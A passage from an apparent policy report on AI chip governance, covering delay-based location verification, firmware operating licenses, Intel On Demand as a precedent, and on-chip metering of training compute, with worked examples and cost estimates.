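Another argument for producing evidence is that owners and governments should find it easier to accept than restrictions on use. Shavit describes the logging scheme as non-coercive because it needs the owner's continuing consent. Ansari contrasts remote shutdown with the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot shut the sites down.

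As CSIS described it in 2025, the Chip Security Act would first require location verification within 180 days and leave stronger measures, such as throttling, to a feasibility study. Supporters say the location checks would produce leads for investigators without slowing the chips.

Mechanisms that produce evidence can still meet objections. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track users' locations and be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. These mechanisms are also not always easier to build than ones that restrict use. Ansari rates software-based location checks as achievable in the near term, but places proof of training in the same research category as hardware off-switches.

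The main objection to relying on evidence is that it does not stop an owner who has already decided to break the rule. Shavit assumes that the owner wants to look compliant, which is reasonable for a company that its government can fine or a country that wants to preserve a treaty, but not for the buyer of a smuggled chip. Even an imperfect restriction on the chip's use may hinder such a buyer more than an excellent record of that use.

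Shavit acknowledges that once a forbidden training run has finished, its owner can copy the model undetected, so a later penalty does not undo the violation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that AI capabilities may improve suddenly and do not follow predictably from training compute. It therefore calls for mechanisms that monitor computations in real time and ideally prevent violations.

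Shavit's scheme can be adapted to catch a run before it finishes if the verifier samples continuously and sets the detection threshold at a fraction of the forbidden amount of computation. Setting the threshold at a tenth of that amount would require about ten times as many inspections, or roughly 7,700 a year instead of 771 for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations among 100,000 chips. Someone would still have to reach the owner and stop the run before it finished.

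## Verifying where a chip is

The snapshots in Shavit's scheme would show what a chip had computed but not which country it was in, which matters most for export controls. Delay-based location verification checks this by timing how quickly a chip answers a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly cannot be far from the sender. Brass and Aarne examined the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank.

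### From a delay to a distance

The chip needs a private key that its owner cannot copy. NVIDIA says that its Blackwell GPUs never expose their fused-in keys to software, firmware or the host system. The check then has five steps, which follow O'Gara and colleagues and a later, unsigned outline also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number. The owner cannot prepare an answer in advance because nobody can predict the number.
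2. The chip signs the number with its private key. Most GPUs cannot run the network exchange themselves, so the host machine's CPU passes the messages along. The CPU cannot produce the signature because it does not have the key.
3. The landmark server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. It uses only its own clock, so it does not have to trust the chip's.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.
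5. It repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time. Congestion only adds delay, so the shortest time gives the tightest limit.

The conversion in step 4 uses this formula:

d ≤ c·t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance between the chip and the server, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a 4 ms round trip puts the chip within 600 km. In optical fiber, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 400 km. The 600 km limit holds whatever equipment the owner uses, but a chip with a radio or laser link could be more than 400 km away. The round-trip time includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit at fiber speed.

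An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot send it before the challenge arrives, so added delay can make the chip look farther away but never nearer. Suppose a chip is 300 km away and the round trip over fiber takes 3 ms. If the owner adds 7 ms, the server's upper limit on the chip's distance grows from 300 to 1,000 km, which is less informative but still correct. A chip that is 1,000 km away cannot reply over fiber in less than 10 ms.

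Several landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance calculated for each one. If two servers are 700 km apart and the chip is within 400 km of each, it must be in the overlap of two circles, a lens about 100 km wide and 390 km long.

Many methods also estimate the chip's likely distance from typical delays in the region. This gives a more precise location but is easier to manipulate. A private fiber link can be faster than the usual internet route and make the chip look nearer than it is, although it cannot exceed the physical speed limit for fiber. Delaying replies to some servers but not others can also shift the estimated position.

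Typical delays can also be a poor guide to distance, so a slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. Brass and Aarne report in the IAPS study that the average round trip from Seoul took about 356 ms to Shanghai and about 349 ms to Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away.

### Landmark servers, cost and accuracy

Brass and Aarne found that showing a chip is outside a restricted country is easier than locating a chip that could be anywhere. In their example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The one-way time between the two cities, taken from real network measurements, is 4.665 ms. A signal in fiber travels at most 933 km in that time, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the limit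 to 4,848 km. The measurement no longer rules out China, so the regulator has a reason to investigate.

If the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip would be about 1,400 km. That circle reaches the Chinese mainland, so an honest owner would fail the check. Brass and Aarne expect such failures to be common, perhaps in more than half of cases. A regulator has to choose between this limit, which nobody can beat, and one based on a slower signal speed, which honest owners can usually meet.

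For worldwide coverage, the IAPS study suggests several landmark servers for each region far from restricted countries, such as South America and Western Europe. In East Asia and Eastern Europe, one server might cover only a major city or a small region. Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen servers at most would probably be enough, and that the system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Their very tentative figures per server are $1,500 to $3,000 for setup and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. For 36 servers over three years, the total would be $270,000 to $810,000.

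*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a much higher cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the server network, plus less than $1 million for firmware. It attributes these figures to Brass and Aarne, whose study does not contain the annual range. Even the higher estimate is small compared with large chip companies' profits, but a government should not treat either estimate as a detailed budget.

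Brass and Aarne put the accuracy of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and where the servers are. Locating a chip more precisely takes more servers. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites research that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmark servers in Europe and 450 in the United States. The estimate of several dozen servers is lower because it is for the easier task of ruling out restricted countries.

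Few tests have used actual AI hardware. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia H100s but give no design or results. Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide more detail in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs and tested whether network delays could confirm the locations that the providers claimed.

In one run, Alpay and Alpay measured delays from a machine in Sofia to 30 public measuring points. The tightest limit on distance was 3,168 km. This ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. For a machine with a B200 GPU, they instead measured delays to the machine from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, one recorded a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, so they discarded it. The other 168 placed the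 machine within 44 km of the claimed data center. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 ms, which limits its distance from the machine to 79 km.

A similar test located a machine with an older V100 GPU only to within 270 km of its claimed site, because the nearest reliable device was farther away. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations. The results support the view that accuracy depends heavily on a nearby measuring point. However, Alpay and Alpay timed replies from an open network port on the host machine, not replies signed by the GPU. The tests therefore located the host but did not show that it contained a particular GPU.

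### Four different claims

Discussions of location verification often run together four claims that need different evidence:

- **This key is here.** A fast reply with a valid signature shows that something able to use the private key was within the calculated distance.
- **This chip is here.** The verifier must also know that nobody has copied the key or moved it out of the chip.
- **This chip is not in a forbidden country.** The whole area in which the chip could be must lie outside that country. A large area may be good enough in Brazil but not near a border. If a landmark server is 100 km from the border, it can rule out the other side only if the reply takes less than 1 ms at fiber speed.
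- **This chip has not moved.** One check shows only where the chip was at that moment. Repeated checks help, but the chip could leave and return between them, or move within the area that the checks allow.

A ban on exports to a country concerns the third claim, so precise location is often unnecessary. Enforcing a license for one data center requires more precision, because the owner could sell the chip to a company across town and the delay might barely change. Brass and Aarne suggest watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual delay, although a change in network routes can look the same. Even proof of all four claims would not identify the user, since someone in a forbidden country could rent the chip remotely.

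### Copied keys and relays

An owner who could copy a chip's key onto another device could keep that device in the permitted country to answer the challenges and send the chip elsewhere. James Petrie, who proposed the firmware licensing design, argues in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that this would be difficult. Nvidia's key is on the die, where it is very small and hard to remove without highly specialized tools. A well-funded smuggler might still try, especially if one technique worked on many chips.

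*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike. In the paper's test, many parts of a GPU try to increase a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which they succeed differs from one GPU to another. Before sale, the maker would run this test on each chip with many random starting numbers and record the results. A landmark server would later send the chip one of these numbers and compare the new result with the record. The server would use each number only once, so the owner could not replay an old answer.

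Tee and Happel ran each of 24 Nvidia H200s ten times with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in total. They matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified the right GPU every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

These results concern identification only. The fingerprint is a promising way to recognize a chip, but it cannot yet be used to locate one. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is a long time for a distance check. A 1 percent variation in running time would be 29 ms, which corresponds to 2,900 km at fiber speed. An owner who found a way to run the test faster could use the time saved to hide a greater distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem and also call for tests on more chips, at different temperatures and after transport.

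A relay is a device near the landmark server that passes messages between the server and a chip somewhere else. If only the distant chip can sign, the check still works because the detour takes extra time. The relay can defeat the check if it can give an acceptable answer itself, which could happen if it had a copied key or if the server timed the host machine instead of the chip.

Attackers can also target the landmark servers. Brass and Aarne cite research in which controlling a third of the servers shifted a location estimate by about 700 km. Servers inside a restricted country would improve accuracy there but be easier for its government to reach. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) partly addresses this risk with a protocol that combines signed delay measurements with statistical methods designed to work even if some participants lie.

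### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a delay check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these checks therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. An owner can also switch a chip off or block the messages. A regulator could require owners to report when they sell a chip or take it out of service, and treat an unexplained failure to respond as a reason to investigate. Some proposals would also disable a chip whose location nobody has verified.

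Data centers without an internet connection are harder to check. They may be the most security-conscious sites, and connecting them just for location checks would weaken the isolation that protects them. O'Gara and colleagues leave this as an open research question. A regulator could exempt such sites from delay checks and inspect them instead, but it would then need to know how many chips each site should have.

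A registry of chips and their expected locations would help with both problems. Without one, a regulator may not notice a chip that has never responded. A registry would also make it harder to fake a location, because a smuggler would need chips that someone had registered near their real destination.

### Other ways to check

The Chip Security Act would not prescribe delay checks, so companies could consider other methods. The table compares what each can prove.

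| Method | What a good result shows | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delay check | Something able to use the chip's key is within a certain distance | The secrecy of the key and the landmark servers |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver calculated these coordinates | The satellite signals, the receiver and its link to the chip |
| Network address | The connection uses an address registered to a certain place | The address records and the absence of a proxy |
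| Short-range tag | The tag is near a reader | The reader's location and the tag's attachment to the chip |
| Host software | A program reported a location | The machine's owner, unless other hardware protects the report |
| Site inspection | Inspectors saw certain equipment at a certain time | The inspectors and their ability to recognize a fake |

Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 meters, but ordinary GPS signals are easy to imitate. In the IAPS study, Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration that did this for about $200. The signals also often don't reach equipment inside a data center. *Remote attestation of device location* (Ramakrishnan, 2024), a patent held by Nvidia, describes a device with both a positioning circuit and a security processor. A signature on the coordinates could show which device reported them, but the coordinates would still be wrong if the satellite signal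 were fake. Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals, which O'Gara and colleagues consider more resistant to imitation. Owners would probably have to install antennas, and the system might also need a secure clock near the chip to detect replayed signals.

Network addresses are easy to check but too easy to disguise to serve as proof, according to *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016). They can still help an investigator decide whether a suspicious delay has an innocent explanation. Tags work only at distances of about 1 cm to 100 meters, so every data center would need trusted readers. Software on the host is easy to distribute, but as with other monitoring programs, the owner may be able to edit it. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia described its own tool to Reuters as a "customer-installed software agent".

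Inspections do not depend on the chip's network connection, but people can stage them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that non-working replicas with serial-number stickers stood in for servers already sent to China, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and, where time allows, verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically. Video inspections cost less, but the auditor has to guard against prerecorded or AI-generated footage, for example by asking staff to hold up a code on camera.

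They also suggest that BIS could pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrived on time was probably still in the country. As with random inspections, about 300 requests would probably reveal whether 1 percent of the registered chips had disappeared. Embassy staff would have to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers. Owners would temporarily lose the use of their chips, though BIS could lend replacements. Data centers already replace some GPUs because of faults. In a study of 1,056 GPUs, about 0.45 percent were replaced per year.

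Avellar and Grunewald recommend using delay checks continuously and reserving video or physical inspections for high-risk exports and suspicious results. This makes good use of limited staff. But it would miss a chip whose copied key kept producing normal results, so inspectors should also visit some sites that have raised no suspicion.

### Who learns the location

A landmark server receives a signed number and determines which key signed it, how long the reply took and which network address it came from. It does not need to see the customer's data or model. Tao Burga, a co-author of CNAS's December 2024 working paper, told AI Frontiers that the method would not reveal what the customer was doing with the chip, or even exactly where the chip was.

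Who receives this information depends on who runs the servers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers set up the network and that BIS periodically request checks. The manufacturer would then hold the measurements and could tell the government only whether the chip had passed. A registry would reveal more, because it links each key to an owner and an expected location. Brass and Aarne leave open whether manufacturers or a government agency should run the checks, and what oversight would prevent misuse.

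More accurate location checks would also reveal more information. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators could use the checks to find large groups of chips that might be training AI models, but they consider this impractical unless locations are accurate to within several kilometers. A network that precise could reveal where a company was building up its computing power, which is far more than an export agency needs to know to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country.

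## Authorizing a chip to run

A location check can show that a chip may have left the permitted country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. An operating license is a signed message that permits a particular chip to run, and the issuer can refuse to renew it if the chip fails the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that renewal can also depend on a report of the chip's activity or proof that the chip has stayed within certain limits.

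An operating license is a small file that the chip reads, whereas "license" in export control usually means a legal document that gives a company a government's permission to ship goods.

### License, meter and throttling action

O'Gara and colleagues take three components from the RAND team's paper:

- The license states how much work the chip may do.
- The meter counts the work the chip has done.
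- The throttling action slows or stops the chip when it has no valid license.

A chip keeps running if its license is forged, its meter undercounts or its owner can switch off the throttling, so all three parts have to work.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example of a license file that contains the chip's identity, an allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles and a license number. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, this allowance would last 7.7 days. The chip's identity prevents an owner from using one license on thousands of chips, and the license number prevents the owner from using it twice. The issuer signs the whole file with its private key.

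Proposals differ on who should hold that key. CNAS mentions the manufacturer or a regulator, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions a national regulator or a treaty body. Petrie would rather not let chip companies decide, because they have a conflict of interest in that refusing a customer would bring them bad publicity. The companies could still use their existing servers to deliver licenses that a regulator had approved and signed.

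Offline licensing is so named because the chip needs no connection to the issuer while it runs. The owner of an isolated data center could email the regulator a list of chip identities and bring the licenses in on a physical drive.

### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie looked for the simplest version that would also work on chips already in use. The chip goes through these steps:

1. It completes secure boot, which here also rejects any firmware version older than a stored minimum, so the owner cannot go back to firmware from before the licensing scheme.
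2. It looks for a license in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
3. It tests the license. The chip identity must match, the license number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the owner cannot replace it without breaking the manufacturer's signature.
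4. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a license and does no computing until it gets one.
5. If a license passes, the chip records its number as used and adds the allowance to the meter.
6. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
7. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification that blocks a return to older versions, and memory that an attacker cannot easily change, which stores the chip's identity and the record of used licenses. A chip without such memory could produce a request containing a random number each time it starts, and run only after the regulator had signed that request. This would prevent license reuse without the need for a record on the chip, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

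Three other features would help but are less important: attestation of the firmware version and of license use, several meters that the chip can compare, and protection against physical tampering.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes secure boot and protection against loading older firmware. Petrie infers that the chip must also have secure memory, because it has to store the minimum allowed firmware version. It is unclear how much of this memory is free for recording licenses.

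Petrie estimated that the work would take about three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, which fits the estimate of a year for suitable chips. It should be simpler than Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining because the firmware does not have to distinguish between kinds of workload. But Petrie had no access to the chips' internal designs and called the estimate rough, and it covers only the engineering. Owners of chips already in use would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, though these measures would do little to persuade someone who already holds a smuggled chip.

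The firmware has to be secure as well as genuine. A chip will accept any signed version at or above its stored minimum, so an owner could indefinitely keep using a release with a flaw in the licensing code. Physical attacks also remain possible, though Petrie, like Ansari, expects them to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

### The CNAS security module

The architecture that CNAS sketched in January 2024 puts these checks in a dedicated, hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module prevents the chip from running unless its firmware and software are valid and up to date. It also checks the chip's operating license where the rules require one. A government could therefore have the module built into all such chips and demand licenses only for some of them, or only later.

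The requirement for up-to-date firmware addresses the flawed release in Petrie's design, because owners would have to install the corrected version. However, an isolated chip cannot detect that a newer version exists. Each new license could therefore state the oldest firmware it works with, so that if an owner refused the correction, the chip would lose its authorization when its current license ran out.

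CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. In the meantime, early firmware versions could go onto chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion, as an extra precaution for exports the government had already decided to allow. Petrie likewise treats firmware as a first stage. The license files could stay the same when better-protected chips arrived, so regulators could keep their approval process.

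### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold a similar service, On Demand, which unlocked selected features of its 4th and 5th generation Xeon server processors through a one-time license or, according to Intel, through pay-as-you-go metered use. The features included circuits that speed up particular tasks, such as moving data. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes how an administrator reads the processor's identity number, downloads an activation key and uploads it to the server.

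Intel's technical documentation describes a counter that only goes up and records how long the processor has had power, along with counters for individual features. An outside party can use attestation to check the records of active features and metered use. Intel thus combined a chip identity, a license, a meter and attestation in a commercial product, which supports the claim that companies know how to build the parts.

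On Demand is much weaker evidence that licensing would work against a hostile owner. A customer without a license still had a working processor and lacked only some extras. Breaking the lock would have saved the price of those extras but risked a dispute with a supplier the customer relied on. The buyer of a smuggled AI chip has no such relationship to lose and would gain the use of the whole chip. A one-time activation also never expires, so it does not test whether thousands of chips can renew their permission on time every month.

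The service does not seem to have lasted. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public software repository on November 10, 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, customers had objected to paying again for circuits already inside the processors they had bought. Their complaint was about price, not security, but buyers of AI chips may similarly object to needing permission to use them. The blog struct (2024) compares the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management, which controls what people can do with films or music they have paid for; in both cases, the designer has to protect a device against its owner.

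### A chip diverted on day 10

Suppose a company installs a 30-day license on a chip and sells the chip to a prohibited buyer on day 10. If the issuer grants no more licenses, the buyer has at most 20 days of use left. For a license of L days and a sale on day t, at most L − t days remain. If smugglers sell chips at random times during the license, the average remaining time is half the license, or 15 days here.

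In Petrie's minimal design, the buyer would get even less from that license, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off, and moving a chip normally means unplugging it. The buyer would then need a spare license. Petrie would ideally let chips store several licenses so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt an honest owner's work, but each unused one would give the buyer another 30 days. To limit stockpiling, the regulator could require an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before it receives more.

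The 20-day limit also depends on the issuer finding out about the sale. Petrie's example license names a chip but not its owner or location, so the seller could keep applying for licenses and pass them to the buyer. The seller would have to lie to the regulator each time, but the license would limit very little without a location check or an inspection that could expose the lie.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats an emergency halt as a main use of offline licensing, but this raises a similar problem because chips keep running until their licenses expire. If licenses last 30 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the issuer stopped all renewals, and more would be if owners had spare licenses.

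### Short licenses and honest owners

Shorter licenses would reduce how much a diverted chip could still be used and speed up an emergency halt, but they would require more renewals. The table is based on chips that run continuously and last three years, roughly the lifespan that O'Gara and colleagues assume for AI chips.

| Length of license | Average use left after diversion | Licenses per chip over three years | Licenses per year for 100,000 chips |
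|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Half a day | 1,095 | 36.5 million |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | About 156 | 5.2 million |
| 30 days | 15 days | About 37 | 1.2 million |
| 90 days | 45 days | About 12 | 0.4 million |
| 1 year | 6 months | 3 | 0.1 million |

Failed renewals are a bigger burden than the number of files, since software could handle most of this traffic. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, the owner of 100,000 chips would have a chip stop about once a month with 30-day licenses and about once a day with one-day licenses. In an isolated data center, staff would also have to carry in each new batch of licenses.

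The chip's memory also limits how short licenses can be. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in the same one-way memory that stores the minimum firmware version, which may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each license took one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licenses of at least 11 days to keep running for three years, and a chip with 30 would need about 37 days. Restarts would use up bits faster, because each one ends the current license early. Very short licenses are therefore a poor fit for a firmware update to existing chips, even if their owners would tolerate them.

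### The issuer's power over customers

An issuer that can stop a smuggler's chip by not renewing its license can stop any other customer's chip the same way. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government could use such a system to control AI activities far beyond what safety requires. Even an issuer that never abused this power would be a target, because an attacker who took over the system could disrupt lawful work.

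The Clipper chip is an inexact precedent for operating licenses. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages, and concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. An operating license does not need to read anyone's data, but customers may object to a government being able to switch off their computers as strongly as they would to eavesdropping.

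One reply is to make licenses narrower. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a license that a developer would need only for certain actions, such as a very large training run, and would receive after passing an audit. Alternatively, a license could be required for everything except a basic set of safe actions that the chip always allows. Either version would leave most customers unaffected even if the issuer turned against them. However, both require more capable hardware, because the chip has to distinguish permitted actions from restricted ones, which Petrie's design avoids. They also do less against smuggling, since the buyer of a smuggled chip could use it for anything that needs no license.

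Longer licenses would give a customer time to challenge a refusal in court before its chips stopped. But with one-year licenses, someone who bought smuggled chips could use them for six months on average. An issuer could give long licenses to established companies in low-risk countries and short ones to other customers, although this would burden honest customers in higher-risk countries the most.

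Governments could also share the power to issue licenses. Besides joint approval, the FlexHEG report considers a looser version in which the signature of any one government in the group is enough. Suppose there are n signatories and a license needs m signatures. To stop a chip, n − m + 1 of them must refuse, while a forger needs m stolen keys. With three governments, the choices are:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Stolen keys that allow forgery |
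|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

Requiring every government's signature gives the best protection against forgery, but it lets any one government shut down every customer by withholding its own. Petrie mentions requiring only two-thirds of the signatures as a defense against a stolen key. With three signatories, this rule also protects customers against a single hostile government.

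In Petrie's design, the manufacturer can bypass shared signing because it signs the firmware that contains the regulators' public keys. The manufacturer, or a government with authority over it, could issue an update that replaced those keys or dropped the requirement for several signatures. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips reject updates to the mechanism unless several countries have approved them, and that laws or even constitutions limit how regulators may use the mechanism.

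## Metering how much a chip computes

An operating license for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles limits a chip only if the chip counts its cycles correctly. Meters on chips could also check the amount of training computation that developers report under the EU AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Designers would have to choose what the meters count, protect the counts from tampering by the chips' owner, and combine the counts from thousands of chips.

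### What a meter can count

O'Gara and colleagues list several units in a table they adapted from the RAND team's paper. The table below adds a column on how each unit can mislead and a row for chip-hours, which Ansari notes cloud providers already record for billing.

| Unit | What it stands for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Includes operations on filler data and leaves out integer arithmetic |
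| Integer operations | High-speed matrix multiplication | A law about floating-point operations may not cover them |
| Memory traffic | Movement of weights, training data and intermediate results | Efficient software moves less data for the same work |
| Traffic between chips, for example over Nvidia's NVLink | Training or inference spread across chips | Some training methods need much less communication |
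| Traffic over PCIe, the usual link to the host machine | Loading data, saving copies of the model, distributed training | Unrelated file transfers add to it |
| Energy | How heavily the hardware is used | Newer chips do more operations with the same energy |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is used | Cycles pass while the arithmetic circuits wait |
| Chip-hours | How long someone had the use of a chip | An idle hour counts the same as a busy one |

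If a chip can have only one meter, Petrie favors counting clock cycles, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. The count gives an upper limit on operations, and the actual number is usually much lower. For example, an H100 can do about 541,000 operations per cycle at most in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10<sup>15</sup> cycles allow at most about 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

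Several meters are safer than one, because an owner would have to falsify them all consistently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends power measurements as a cross-check because they are hard to falsify without physically changing the equipment. For example, if a chip reported almost no operations while drawing full power, its operation count might have been falsified.

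### The counters already on the H100

According to Ansari, the RAND team found that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. RAND suggested adding logic to compare these counts with a maximum set by a license. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists similar measurements that Nvidia's monitoring software can read on the company's GPUs from the H100 generation onward.

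Nvidia engineers have tested how well such counters measure AI work. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, used two of them. One gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are active. The other gives the clock speed. The estimate is:

share of peak speed = tensor core activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

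Suppose the tensor cores of an H100 are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 1,500 MHz. Their maximum is 1,830 MHz, so the chip is working at 0.5 × 1,500 ÷ 1,830, or 41 percent of its peak. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations per second, so it is performing about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The formula leaves out the chip's other arithmetic circuits, but Pedersen and colleagues cite a finding that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 percent of the operations in a typical layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models.

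In controlled tests, the estimate was typically one or two percentage points too high, mainly because of padding. The chip multiplies matrices in fixed-size blocks, fills incomplete blocks with zeros, and counts the operations on those zeros. For large matrices that did not divide evenly into blocks, padding added about 5 percent to the count on average and up to 12 percent. A training run that needed 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could therefore register as 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> and appear to cross the EU threshold. A rule has to specify whether it limits the operations the model needs or those the hardware performs.

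Pedersen and colleagues also compared the hardware estimate with the figures that training software reported for 608 jobs. The largest disagreements came from faulty formulas in the software. For one model trained on 288 GPUs, the software overstated the number of operations about threefold because it miscalculated the size of some of the model's parts. Excluding the 82 jobs affected by such errors raised the correlation between the two measures from 0.53 to 0.78. A developer can report a badly wrong figure in good faith, and a hardware meter would help catch the error.

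### Why these counts are not yet evidence

Nobody had a reason to falsify the counters in those tests, which used Nvidia's own jobs, but an owner hiding a forbidden training run would. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that whoever controls the host machine can reset a GPU's counters and forge or suppress their readings, and that the H100 has no sealed log of past readings.

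A secure meter needs protection all the way from the circuit that counts to the key that signs the readings. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a security module can work correctly and still sign a false number if someone changed the reading before it arrived.

The count also has to survive a loss of power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. Without the capacitor, a chip that runs at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and saves hourly could lose up to 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations from its count each time the power fails.

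Monfared and colleagues explore a way to detect GPU use without trusted counters. A remote computer sends the GPU a task, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer, which tends to arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else. They describe the results as indicators of use, not proof. Even a reliable version would show only that a chip was busy, whereas applying a compute threshold requires knowing the total compute used for a particular model.

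### A training run on 10,000 chips

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 10,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second:

- Together, the chips perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.
- The run takes 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- Each chip performs 10<sup>21</sup> operations, one ten-thousandth of the total.

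A single chip would need about 790 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a per-chip limit of that size would never take effect. Lowering the limit to 10<sup>21</sup> would not help, because any chip running at the same rate would reach it in 29 days, even if it spent that time on hundreds of small, unrelated jobs. A rule on training runs therefore needs records combined across chips.

### Joining the records

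The simplest method is to add up the operation counts of all chips that worked on the same job. Each record would need the chip's identity, the period, the number of operations and the name of the job. Data center operators already combine other measurements in a similar way. NVIDIA's *data collection rationale* lists a unique identifier for each GPU, which links the GPU's measurements and helps track its health. The name of the job is less reliable, because the owner supplies it. An owner who declared the example run as ten separate jobs could report ten totals of 10<sup>24</sup>.

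*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes counting the operations used to train a model by tracing the computation from chip to chip. When a chip passes an intermediate result to another chip, the secure processor beside it attaches a verifiable "receipt" for the operations that went into the result. The next chip's secure processor does the same. A verifier can then trace the receipts from the finished model back to the random numbers that training started from, and add up the operations.

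Adding the totals on the receipts would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 10 operations and sends the result to chips B and C, which perform 10 more each. B and C each issue a receipt for 20 operations, including A's 10. If chip D combines their results and adds the receipts, it gets 40, although A, B and C performed only 30 operations in total. Chips exchange results throughout training, so the error would grow with every exchange. The receipts need to show where the operations came from, so that the verifier counts A's work once. This takes a lot of record keeping. One entry per chip per minute would come to more than 400 million entries for the example run.

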